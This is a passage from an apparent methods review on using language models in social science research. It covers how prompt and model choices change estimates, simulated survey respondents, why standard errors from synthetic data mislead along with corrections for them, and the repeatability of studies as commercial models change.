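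Misra's reply does not apply to every revision. Researchers who rewrite a prompt because the model returned essays instead of numbers, or who pick the prompt that best reproduces real human answers, are not choosing it because the output matches their expectations. Misra has no data on how often researchers do that, and published papers are unlikely to reveal it. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of such papers, found that researchers mainly justified their prompts on the grounds that they had followed the guidelines for human annotators, relied on earlier literature, or tested several candidates. Such a test finds only the best prompt in a small set that the researcher chose by intuition.

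### How much the estimates vary

The researcher's expectation can influence the result only if reasonable prompts give different answers. Ludwig and colleagues measured how much the answers differed, using their 2019 headlines about listed companies. They used nine prompts to ask each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, whether each headline was positive, negative or neutral news for the company. Two prompts differed only in the format of the reply, four gave the model a persona such as an expert in finance, and three told it to think carefully or step by step. For each combination of model and prompt, they regressed the company's later stock return on the model's label.

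They also had four models label the policy topics of 10,000 Congressional bills using a range of prompts, then estimated how the topics relate to facts about each bill and its sponsor. The table shows how some of these estimates, in percentage points, vary across models and prompts.

| Relationship | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive headline and return after 1 day | −2.48 | −0.22 | 0.08 |
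| Positive headline and return after 10 days | −1.58 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
| Democratic sponsor and health topic | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Democratic sponsor and government operations topic | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Senate origin and public lands topic | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Depending on the model and prompt, positive news can appear to precede a clear rise or a clear fall in the share price over ten days. The table may exaggerate this difference somewhat, because the regressions also include the model's own rating of how big the news is and let the effect of the label vary with that rating. Each coefficient therefore applies to headlines rated zero, and a model may use the rating scale differently under different prompts.

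The results for bills are steadier. Ludwig and colleagues report 15 relationships between topics and bill characteristics, and the middle 90% of estimates clearly includes both positive and negative values for only one, between government operations and Democratic sponsors. The sizes still differ a good deal. A Democratic sponsor makes the health label 0.3 points more likely under some combinations of model and prompt and 1.6 points more likely under others. Statistical significance also varies across combinations in both applications.

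Different prompts can all err in the same direction, so the range of their results is not a reliable margin of error. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports a test in which Mistral, an open-weight model, classified the stance of texts on abortion. It labelled 37.1% of them as opposed to abortion when the prompt emphasised safety, and 53.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The share was 67.5% according to the reference labels. Every prompt gave too low a figure, so the range excluded the reference share and averaging the results would not have corrected the error.

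Baumann and colleagues estimated how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They gathered 37 labelling tasks from published social science and ran them on 18 models with five to seven prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared the results from human and model labels for each. Their overall error rate is half the sum of the rates of false positives, missed effects and effects with the wrong sign. It was 31% for the best model, GPT-4o, and about 50% for the smallest models, compared with about 62% for conclusions drawn at random.

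Those risks apply even to a researcher who chooses a model and prompt without looking at the result, and a researcher who searches for a particular result can usually find it. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Restricting the search to the seven best models lowered the rate of false differences to about 70% and the rate of hidden ones to about 68%.

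Part of the overall error rate comes from using a fixed significance threshold. A few changed labels can move a p-value from 0.04 to 0.06, and two teams of human annotators might also reach different conclusions in such cases. Baumann and colleagues found false-positive rates approaching 70% when the p-value from human labels was near 0.05. But errors were also common far from the threshold, where small differences in labelling should not matter.

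They also report that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation that their regression could explain. But the regression recorded only whether a prompt was detailed and whether it included examples, and all its variables together explained just 15% of the variation in errors. So neither detail nor examples reliably protect a researcher from errors, but the exact wording of a prompt could still have large effects.

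### Analytic flexibility in simulated samples

Simulating people requires further choices, such as how to describe each person and whether to ask the questions together or one at a time. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that such choices multiply. With five models, nine prompts, four temperatures and two ways of handling invalid answers, a researcher already has 360 possible versions of the same study.

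Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 real people who had completed two psychological scales. One scale measured the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins ran the simulation under 252 configurations, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail and the grouping of the questions. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the real people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the usable configurations. The most accurate configuration, GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1 with detailed demographics and separate questions, gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

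The human correlation comes from only 85 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the human data in two, one half predicted the correlation in the other about as poorly as a typical configuration did. The small sample therefore makes it hard to say which configurations are accurate. But it cannot explain why the configurations disagree, because they all simulated the same 85 people. Random draws by the model are not the main reason either, since the range was just as wide among configurations with a temperature of zero.

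Cummins then returned to a widely cited 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, which had used GPT-3 to fill in answers to an American election survey. They removed one answer at a time, had the model supply it from the person's other answers, and checked whether pairs of answers were as closely associated as in the real data. The correlation between the real and simulated strengths of association was 0.72. Cummins tried 66 other configurations on 500 of the respondents, and 53 of those configurations produced enough usable answers. Their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original result is therefore a poor guide to how well another configuration would work. The spread is not evidence that Argyle and colleagues searched for a favourable setup, and they used an older model that Cummins did not include.

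Researchers also cannot assume that the configuration that did best in one study will do well in another. GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5, with a full description of each person, did best on the election survey but worse than most at recovering the correlation between the psychological scales. Cummins suggests choosing a configuration on one half of the human data and testing it on the other. In the study of 85 people, the configuration that came within 0.003 of the human correlation in the first half missed it by 0.381 in the second. In the election study, with 500 people, the best configuration scored 0.877 in the first half and 0.804 in the second. The method therefore seems to need a fairly large human sample.

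Newer models also differ in their predictions, as Huang and Lee (2026) found in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. They had three models predict how 340 Americans answered two questions about vaccines, based on six personal characteristics. Of the real respondents, 4% disagreed that vaccines are safe. Given the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would disagree, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would.

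Huang and Lee also tried different prompts, placing party affiliation earlier in the description or presenting the task as a formal survey record. When Claude predicted confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, the formal style raised the measured agreement between its predictions and individual answers. It also moved Claude's overall distribution of answers further from the real one, which did not happen with the other two models. The gain in agreement was itself doubtful, because the average squared error rose slightly. The agreement score they used can increase when predictions become more spread out, even if they are no more accurate. A researcher who chose the prompt by this score would have gotten a worse estimate of public opinion.

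### Limiting the search

Misra suggests collecting prompts from many people and averaging the results. In the carbon-tax example, both researchers would then report 60%. Their expectations would no longer affect the result, but it would still be six points too high. Cummins recommends reporting the results of every configuration, as do Baumann and colleagues, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the choice. That makes selective reporting harder, but as Ludwig and colleagues point out, it is unclear what anyone has learned if 60% of combinations suggest a positive relationship and 40% a negative one.

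Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, works less well with a language model than with people. It protects only because the data do not exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that an existing model is always available, so a researcher can try many prompts in private and then register the one that worked. They propose registering the full procedure and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

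One study tested 20 models and 11 configurations on two questions with known answers. In one, the models had to pick out AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed, so the true share was presumably zero. In the other, they judged which of two daily food diaries contained fewer calories, and the correct answer should have been the second day half the time. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered test on xAI's Grok 4.20, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model no longer did.

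The diary result may overstate how well changing the model removes false effects. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect when the second day won in at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model can reach that figure by chance, and chance results tend to disappear on a second try. In both tasks, more than a quarter of the false effects remained after the change of model, and a new model can also introduce its own errors. A validation sample addresses the search across prompts and models more directly, because after correction every prompt and model yields an estimate of the same quantity.

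### What the model assumes when the prompt is silent

Even a researcher who writes one prompt template and never revises it can get biased results from a simulated experiment. Gui and Toubia (2023) explain why in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. In an experiment with people, a researcher can randomly assign prices and be confident that the shoppers and their circumstances are otherwise alike on average. In a simulation, the model generates the shopper's circumstances from the prompt, which includes the price, so those circumstances can vary with the price.

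Gui and Toubia took 40 supermarket products and varied each price from zero to twice the normal level. They first asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details the prompt left open. At higher prices, the model supplied higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. They then asked the model whether the shopper would buy the product. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, purchases fell steadily as the price rose. In the simulation, purchases rose at first and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

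The difference is easy to write down. Let u stand for everything the prompt leaves unsaid. The experiment is meant to estimate

Σ_u P(buy | price, u) × P(u),

where the circumstances u have the same distribution at every price. The simulation instead produces

Σ_u P(buy | price, u) × P(u | price),

where the circumstances change with the price. Suppose shoppers buy a product 80% of the time if it costs no more than its rival and 20% of the time if it costs more. Both cost $5, and the researcher raises the product's price to $8. If the rival stays at $5, purchases fall from 80% to 20%. But if the model assumes in half the cases that the rival now costs $8 too, purchases fall only to 50%, and the researcher measures half the true effect.

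Gui and Toubia argue that better models will not solve this, because the prompt is ambiguous. It could be about what happens when someone sets the price to $8, or about what shoppers do where the price happens to be $8. These questions have different answers, so no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt. This is true, but a model that always took the first meaning would serve experimenters well enough. Whether future models will do so by default is an empirical question.

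One remedy is to specify more of the circumstances. Adding demographic descriptions brought the simulated demand curve closer to the human one but did not make them match. When Gui and Toubia also stated the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often do not check the rival's price, but mentioning it in the prompt made it decisive. In another test, Gui and Toubia described real survey participants to the model, starting with 14 demographic facts and adding psychological and financial traits until there were 30. The predictions improved at first and then got worse.

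More detail can also help. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated older Europeans from either seven demographic facts or about 175 of their own survey answers. With demographics alone, the simulated answers clustered around the average and included too few mistakes on financial knowledge questions. The longer descriptions reduced both problems. In a related test on Americans, only the longer descriptions reproduced an earlier finding that risk tolerance, financial knowledge and attention to the future interact to affect retirement saving. Even then, some effects had the wrong size or direction. Garzón and colleagues were predicting people's attitudes, and a person's other answers are informative about those. In a pricing experiment, extra traits may only lead the model to give less weight to the price.

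Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. In a revised prompt, they tell it that the price is random, what its range is and that the customer sees only one price. With human subjects, researchers usually hide the design so that people do not adjust their behaviour to what they think the researcher wants. A model given the design could similarly produce a textbook demand curve. But the revised prompt brought predictions closer to the human survey for every model tested, reducing the error by between 1% and more than 60%. The same prompt also changed the model's role from the customer to an expert predicting a customer's choice, so the information about random prices may not account for all of the improvement.

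For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted share of buyers fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still far too large for setting a price. Training the model further on the human survey reduced the error much more, to 13 points with the original prompt and 11 with the revised one. When Gui and Toubia added unrelated records of Amazon purchases to the training data, the error rose to 23 points with the original prompt but only to 12 with the revised one. They measured these errors on product groups they had left out of the training data, so the survey does not need to cover the product of interest, but it does need real people's responses to random prices.

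## Why standard errors from synthetic samples mislead

For a given model and prompt, statistical software computes the standard error of any estimate using only the spread and number of the model's answers. The calculation uses no data from the real population, so the standard error measures how precisely the sample estimates a feature of the model's own distribution, Q.

### The gap and the sampling error

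Let b be an average of m independent draws from Q, such as the share of synthetic respondents who favour a carbon tax, and let σ² be the variance of a single answer under Q. The mean squared error of b, its average squared distance from the real value β(P), is

E[(b − β(P))²] = [β(Q) − β(P)]² + σ²/m.

The first term is the square of the real–synthetic gap and does not depend on m. The second is the sampling variance. The software estimates its square root, σ/√m, and reports this estimate as the standard error.

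Suppose 50% of adults favour the tax, but the model returns "yes" 55% of the time. The table gives the reported standard error, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) and the coverage of the usual 95% interval.

| Draws | Standard error | Typical error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | 83% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 5.6 points | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5.2 points | 11% |
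| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points | almost 0% |

Suppose opinion is evenly split between two answers, but a model gives one of them 55% of the time. With 100 draws, the 95% confidence interval extends almost 10 points either side of the estimate, so it includes 50% whenever the estimate is below about 60%, which happens about 83% of the time. With 10,000 draws, the interval extends only one point either side, and the estimate would have to fall about eight standard errors below 55% for the interval to include 50%. A researcher testing whether opinion is evenly split would wrongly reject that hypothesis 17% of the time with 100 draws and 89% of the time with 1,000.

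Extra draws improve the estimate slightly but make its confidence interval misleading. No matter how many answers the model generates, the typical error never falls below five points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 100 real adults. A pollster who interviews those adults can calculate this error from a formula, but the model's user cannot.

Tan and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* that the usual interval covers β(Q), the value in the synthetic population, at the stated confidence level, rather than β(P), the value in the real one. Their example uses questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people rate groups and parties from 0 to 100. Intervals computed from a GPT model's simulated ratings were too narrow and missed the real averages.

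### Data without limit

Misra argues that synthetic data are in principle unlimited and cost almost nothing, so a researcher has no particular reason to stop at 1,000 answers or at a million, and can make the standard error as small as they like. Anyone who took that standard error at face value would have to accept every conclusion from synthetic data as perfect, and nobody would need real data again. Misra considers this unreasonable and concludes that such standard errors are meaningless.

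The standard error from a synthetic sample indicates how much the result would change if the researcher ran the same prompt again, so calling it meaningless goes a little too far. It helps the researcher decide when further draws would waste money, but it does not indicate how far the result is from the truth. To address this, Misra gives each synthetic observation a reduced weight λ. Another approach limits the number of draws, using questions with known human answers to calibrate the limit.

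### Too little variation

The model can also get the spread of answers wrong. Tan and Zrnic cite a finding by Bisbee and colleagues that language models' answers vary less than those in real surveys. Suppose ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 among real people and 10 among synthetic respondents. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the average is 0.8 for the real sample and 0.3 for the synthetic one. A pollster would need to survey 6,250 real people to get a standard error as small as the synthetic sample's.

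Understating the spread of responses matters most when researchers use a silicon sample to plan a real experiment. Suppose a message raises ratings by 5 points, and the model reproduces this effect exactly. If the standard deviation is 25 points among real people but 10 in the simulation, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations among real people and 0.5 in the simulation. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the textbook calculation gives about 390 people per group using the real spread, but 63 using the simulated one. A researcher who recruits 63 real people per group has only about a 20% chance of detecting the effect.

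In a regression, the consequences depend on which variation is missing. If the generative model halves every deviation from the average, the slope and its standard error both halve. Their ratio, the t-statistic, stays the same, so the test is unaffected, but the estimated effect is half its true size. If the model instead preserves the average differences between groups and halves only the spread within them, the slope is right but its standard error halves, so the t-statistic doubles. A demographic characteristic that explains 10% of the variation in real answers would then appear to explain 31% of the variation in synthetic ones.

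### Answers that share one model

The formula σ/√m assumes independent answers. Separate draws from a fixed model and prompt are independent of one another as draws from Q, but as measurements of the population they all share the model's error. Survey statisticians know a similar problem from interviewing many people in one village, who resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the country. If ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same cluster, m answers carry as much information as

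m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even a small ρ matters when m is large. If ρ is 0.01, 10,000 answers are worth about 100, and no number of answers is worth more than 1/ρ = 100. A survey of many villages can estimate ρ by comparing them. A silicon sample from one model and prompt is a single village, so it contains no information about ρ. Adding other models helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

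An error that is the same for every respondent changes a regression's intercept but not its slopes. But a generative model may also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose young and old adults favour a policy equally, but support in the model's output is three points higher among the young. A test will show a significant age difference about 16% of the time with 500 synthetic respondents per group, and about 99% of the time with 10,000 per group.

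Researchers sometimes create a more ordinary kind of dependence by drawing many answers for each description of a person. With 200 descriptions, 50 answers to each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same description, the usual standard error is about five times too small. Clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each description, correct this but not the error that all 200 descriptions share.

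### Generators trained on real records

A researcher or agency can also train a generator on a table of real records. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network produces artificial records and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first to make its records more realistic. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into records step by step. Both kinds of generator learn from a sample of the population, which gives them a link to it that a silicon sample lacks. Standard errors computed from the artificial records are still wrong, because the software treats those records as new observations.

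Suppose the generator learns from n real records and the analyst draws m artificial ones. In the best case, where the generator has the right form and learns efficiently, the variance of the estimate is

σ²/m + σ²/n.

The usual standard error leaves out the variation that arises because a different set of n people would have produced a different generator. Raab, Nowok and Dibben proposed correcting for this by multiplying the standard error by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of synthetic records. If m = n, the factor is √2, and the uncorrected 95% interval covers the true value only 83% of the time. As m grows, the corrected standard error approaches σ/√n, the value for the original records, so adding synthetic records cannot make the estimate more precise than one from the original records.

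Pooling real and artificial records causes the same problem. Abdel-Azim and colleagues note that pooling methods usually leave out the uncertainty from generating the data. If an analyst adds 4,500 artificial records to 500 real ones, the software computes the standard error as if all 5,000 were real. Even with an ideal generator, a 95% interval for an average would contain the true value only about 45% of the time.

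### False positives and slow convergence

In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023) tested whether the √2 correction is enough. They simulated patients with five characteristics (age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death), drawing 200 original datasets at each of five sizes from 50 to 5,000 patients. They then trained several generators on each dataset and used each generator to produce a synthetic dataset of the same size. The generators included conventional statistical models, such as those in the Synthpop software, and deep neural networks, such as CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables.

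With the usual standard errors, tests at the 5% level rejected true hypotheses about average age more than 5% of the time. The correction lowered the rate to about 5% for the statistical generators, but the tests then missed more real effects. For the deep generators, the rate stayed too high even with the correction. CTGAN's usual standard error for average age became less accurate with more data, going from 46% too small with 50 patients to 79% too small with 5,000.

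Standard errors from synthetic samples mislead because estimates from these samples converge slowly. With real data, the standard error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), so a hundredfold increase in sample size divides it by ten. For the share of patients on therapy, the estimated exponent with CTGAN was −0.19. At that rate, the same increase reduces the true variability only to about 42% of its starting value, while the standard formula gives 10%. The √(1 + m/n) correction cannot close this growing gap because its derivation assumes the n^(−0.5) rate.

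Decruyenaere and colleagues attribute the slow rate to how deep generators are trained. Developers restrain these networks from copying the training records and tune them for overall resemblance to the data. This leaves errors in particular features, such as an average or a regression coefficient. The resemblance score used to tune CTGAN compared one variable at a time, so it could not detect errors in the relationships between variables. In the tuned CTGAN's synthetic data, the effect of age on death almost disappeared, even with 5,000 patients.

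They then treated 45,222 people from an American census dataset as the population, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and generated 5,000 synthetic records from each sample. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals with the usual and the corrected standard errors.

| Data | Average age: usual | Average age: corrected | Effect of age on income: usual | Effect of age on income: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
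| Real samples | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

Synthpop's coverage of 83.5% for average age is almost exactly what the formula predicts when the synthetic sample is as large as the original (m = n), and the correction fixes the shortfall. The correction is not enough for the effect on income, probably because Synthpop generated income from other variables, some of which it had modelled with flexible decision trees. With CTGAN's data, a test of the true average age would wrongly reject it 88% of the time, or 87% after correction.

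These datasets are simple, and deep networks may be a poor choice for them. The study did not include diffusion or language models, but Decruyenaere and colleagues expect the same problem with them, since developers also optimise those models for a general criterion instead of a particular estimand.

### Distorted relationships

Keret and Shojaie (2025), in *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression*, found large errors in regression coefficients estimated from synthetic data. They simulated records with a count outcome and 19 explanatory variables, only six of which affect the count. They trained a GAN on 200 or 500 of these records, ran the correct regression on an equal number of synthetic records, and repeated the process 500 times. One coefficient had a true value of 0.9, so moving the variable from 0 to 1 multiplies the expected count by about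 2.5. Estimates of this coefficient from the original data averaged 0.88 and 0.90 for the two sample sizes. Those from the synthetic data averaged 0.23 for both, which corresponds to an increase of only about a quarter.

The GAN was too slow to train repeatedly on larger datasets, so Keret and Shojaie used Synthpop, here with decision trees, for a test with 20,000 records. The coefficient averaged 0.82, which is much closer to the true value. But the remaining error is almost twice the estimate's standard deviation across repetitions, so confidence intervals would still often fail to contain the true value.

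A good predictive score, the usual check on artificial tables, does not rule out such errors when the question is causal. Kim, Xu and Lin (2025), in *A Technical Exploration of Causal Inference with Hybrid LLM Synthetic Data*, trained the language model GPT-2 on 5,740 records in which a treatment raised the probability of an outcome by 42 percentage points. A predictor trained on GPT-2's artificial records ranked real cases almost as well as one trained on the real records, scoring 0.75 against 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. But the estimated treatment effect was about 50 points in the artificial records and 38 to 40 in the real ones. GPT-2 is small and old, so the size of the error may not carry over to newer models.

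### The classical combining rules

Statistical agencies that release several synthetic datasets have long had rules for calculating a standard error from them. The analyst estimates the quantity of interest in each of the M datasets and averages the results. Let B be the variance between the M estimates, and W the average of their squared standard errors. *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023) gives the original rule for fully synthetic data, in which the variance of the averaged estimate is

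T = (1 + 1/M)B − W.

The estimates differ across datasets because the agency draws new parameters for each one and because each is a finite sample. W measures the variation from finite sampling. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty about the parameters, which reflects the limited size of the agency's original sample.

Suppose the original sample gives an estimate with a variance of 1, and the agency releases ten synthetic datasets of the same size. Drawing the parameters adds 1 to the variance between datasets, and sampling the records adds another 1. The between-dataset variance B is therefore about 2, the average within-dataset variance W is about 1, and the estimated total variance is T = 1.1 × 2 − 1 = 1.2. This is correct, because the original sample contributes 1 and averaging ten datasets leaves 2/10 from the synthesis.

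Suppose an analyst draws ten datasets from one trained GAN. The parameters stay fixed, so B is only about 1 and T = 1.1 × 1 − 1 = 0.1. The true variance is at least 1.1, because the GAN also learned from a limited sample. For ten datasets from a language model, the rule measures how much their average varies around β(Q), but not how far β(Q) is from β(P).

The analyst therefore has to know how the data were made. *On integrating the number of synthetic data sets m* (2022) explains that the right formula depends on whether the datasets are fully or partially synthetic and whether the agency used a Bayesian method. Räisä and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, add the assumption that generating the data does not bias the later analysis. An agency can try to meet these conditions with a model it has specified itself. Retraining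 a GAN on resampled records would make its parameters vary but not remove the bias. Users of a commercial language model cannot draw new parameters. They also cannot apply the √(1 + m/n) correction, because n, the number of people from the relevant population whose answers the model learned from, is unknown.

### Corrections that use the original records

The corrections that work for deep generators put information from the real records back into the analysis. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*, propose shifting the artificial data. To correct an average, the data holder generates about a million records, subtracts their average from the real sample's average, and adds the difference to every artificial value. For a regression coefficient, the shift depends on the part of the explanatory variable that the other variables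 do not predict. The analyst then applies the √(1 + m/n) correction as before.

In their simulations, this raised CTGAN's convergence exponent for average age from 0.01 to 0.50, the normal rate. They also repeatedly sampled 500 patients from a large stroke trial and used the method to estimate aspirin's effect on the risk of death. Seven of the first 15 intervals from unshifted artificial data missed the true effect, even with corrected standard errors, but all 15 included it after the shift. The method did not fully restore coverage for CTGAN's regression coefficients, and the data holder must know in advance which quantities analysts will want. The resulting estimates are also no more precise than those from the original data, so a researcher who already has those data gains nothing by estimating the same quantity from artificial data.

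Keret and Shojaie's correction does not require the data holder to anticipate the analysis. The holder releases the artificial records along with a table of sums, containing the total of the products of each pair of variables in the real data. These sums are enough to compute an ordinary linear regression exactly. That regression has the wrong form for counts or yes/no outcomes, but it accurately summarises how the real outcome varies with the other variables. The analyst discards the artificial outcomes and finds the coefficients β that solve

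Σ [x·θ − μ(x·β)] x = 0,

where the sum runs over the artificial records, x holds a record's explanatory variables, θ is the linear regression from the real data and μ is the correct form, such as the exponential function for counts. On the real records, the standard estimate of β satisfies this equation exactly. The generator therefore only has to reproduce the explanatory variables well enough for the equation to hold approximately.

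In the GAN experiments, this method estimated the coefficient of 0.9 at 0.90 and 0.91, and its 95% intervals covered the true value 97% and 95% of the time. The method works only for variables in the form in which the holder released them, so an analyst cannot add an interaction or take a logarithm. The sums also offer no formal privacy guarantee, and anyone who obtained them both with and without a particular person could work out that person's record.

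## Model changes and the repeatability of a study

The usual formulas for sampling error treat the model's distribution Q as fixed. But Q can change during a study, and researchers who rerun the prompts a year later may find that the model has changed or is no longer available. Social scientists often check published work by running the original code on the original data and expect exactly the same numbers, but they will often get different numbers if the code sends prompts to a language model.

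### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Some of the variation comes from randomly sampling tokens, which happens at any temperature above zero, and the size of this variation is easy to predict. If a model answers "yes" 55% of the time and a researcher twice collects 1,000 independent answers, the two shares will be within 4.4 percentage points of each other about 95% of the time. A larger difference suggests that something else has changed.

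Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the output can still vary. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A commercial service processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences in token scores are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the software picks, and every later token then depends on a different text. One-word labels change only in borderline cases, but when a model reasons at length before answering, its output can diverge at many more points.

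*Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, lists hardware, batching and the behaviour of the API (the interface through which programs send prompts) as causes of such differences. It also cites a finding that variation in a model's output can be larger than the variation from the choice of test cases.

Developers also change which model a name refers to. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, give the example of OpenAI's API, which offers both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-chat-latest. Names that contain "latest" refer to the current version, which OpenAI updates without announcing the change. A researcher who used such a name in March and again in June may have used two different models without knowing it.

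A service can also change Q by changing its system prompt, even if the parameters stay the same. Researchers who use the API usually avoid the long instructions in a developer's chat app, but they cannot confirm that the service adds no text of its own.

Eventually the developer withdraws the model. Argyle and colleagues simulated American voters with GPT-3, which OpenAI no longer offers. Other researchers can repeat the procedure on a newer model, but a different result would not show that the original was wrong.

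### Repeated runs over time

Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling studied these problems in *Replication for Language Models* (2024). According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, Barrie and his colleagues gave the same model the same labelling tasks over several months. In a separate exercise, they repeated one task many times and averaged the output. The output varied substantially in both exercises, enough to affect the estimates and statistical significance in later regressions. Results also differed considerably between models and between versions of a model.

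Barrie and colleagues had the models and crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, label texts in repeated rounds. Most of the models' results varied more from round to round than the crowd workers' did, but an open-weight Llama model installed on the researchers' own computers varied less. This suggests that much of the instability came from the commercial services rather than from language models as such, although one local model is weak evidence for a general rule.

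Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison is unfair because it sets several models against a single pool of workers. Several pools, or a new team of research assistants each month, might have varied more. This objection weakens the claim that people are more consistent than models, but it doesn't affect the finding that one model gave different results in different months, which is what matters to someone trying to repeat a study.

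*Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o did the same task ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms explained about 20% of the variance in its average score. This percentage does not measure the size of the swings, and their cause is uncertain. But a researcher who runs all the control prompts on Monday morning and all the treatment prompts on Friday night could mistake such a rhythm for a treatment effect. Mixing the two sets and running the prompts in random order avoids this.

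Synthetic respondents can be about as consistent as people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) measures this with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between respondents rather than from changes between repeats. With about 30 synthetic respondents per model and 20 repeats, the correlation was 0.89 for Google's gemini-3-flash and 0.67 for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, compared with 0.78 in published studies of people. The comparison is rough because people may change their minds between interviews or remember their earlier answers, while a model normally starts afresh with each prompt.

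Open-weight models can be very stable across runs. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had Google's Gemma 4 classify political advertisements and measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises false alarms and missed cases. Three runs scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. Runs with similar scores can still differ in individual labels, and a few changed labels on influential observations can shift a regression coefficient. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore recommend repeating the whole analysis and reporting how much the coefficients vary, as well as the scores.

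### When a replication succeeds

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose no longer requiring replications to produce identical output. The original researchers would run the task several times and report the average result and its standard deviation. A replication would succeed if its result fell within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average.

This standard suits random output, but it needs more than a few runs. Suppose the results follow a normal distribution and the model has not changed. If the original researchers did only three runs, their estimate of the standard deviation is so uncertain that a single new run would fall outside the margin about 23% of the time. With 20 runs, the rate drops to about 7%.

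A replication can also fail because the developer has replaced the model with one that better matches human answers, in which case the new result will be more accurate than the old one.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) reports tests of several models on a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time in both April and October 2024. The results were identical, but human players ask for a range of amounts, so GPT-4 was a poor substitute for them in both months.

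Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr examined the same issue in a market research survey about plant-based meat alternatives. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on their research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), summarises the study. The researchers repeated the survey in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. For comparison, they collected three human samples through Prolific, an online panel. The data comprised 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

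The researchers created the synthetic respondents in three ways. The simplest was to ask for a whole batch in one prompt. In the iterative method, the model built up the respondents sequentially. In the two-stage method, it first created a varied set of personas, then expanded them into a larger sample. The table shows how often results passed a check for consistency between waves.

| Source of the answers | Average pass rate |
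|---|---|
| Single-prompt batches | 0.59 |
| Iterative generation | 0.75 |
| Two-stage generation | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The low figure for batches makes sense because the model generates each respondent in a batch from text that includes the earlier ones, so a few random draws near the start can affect all the rest.

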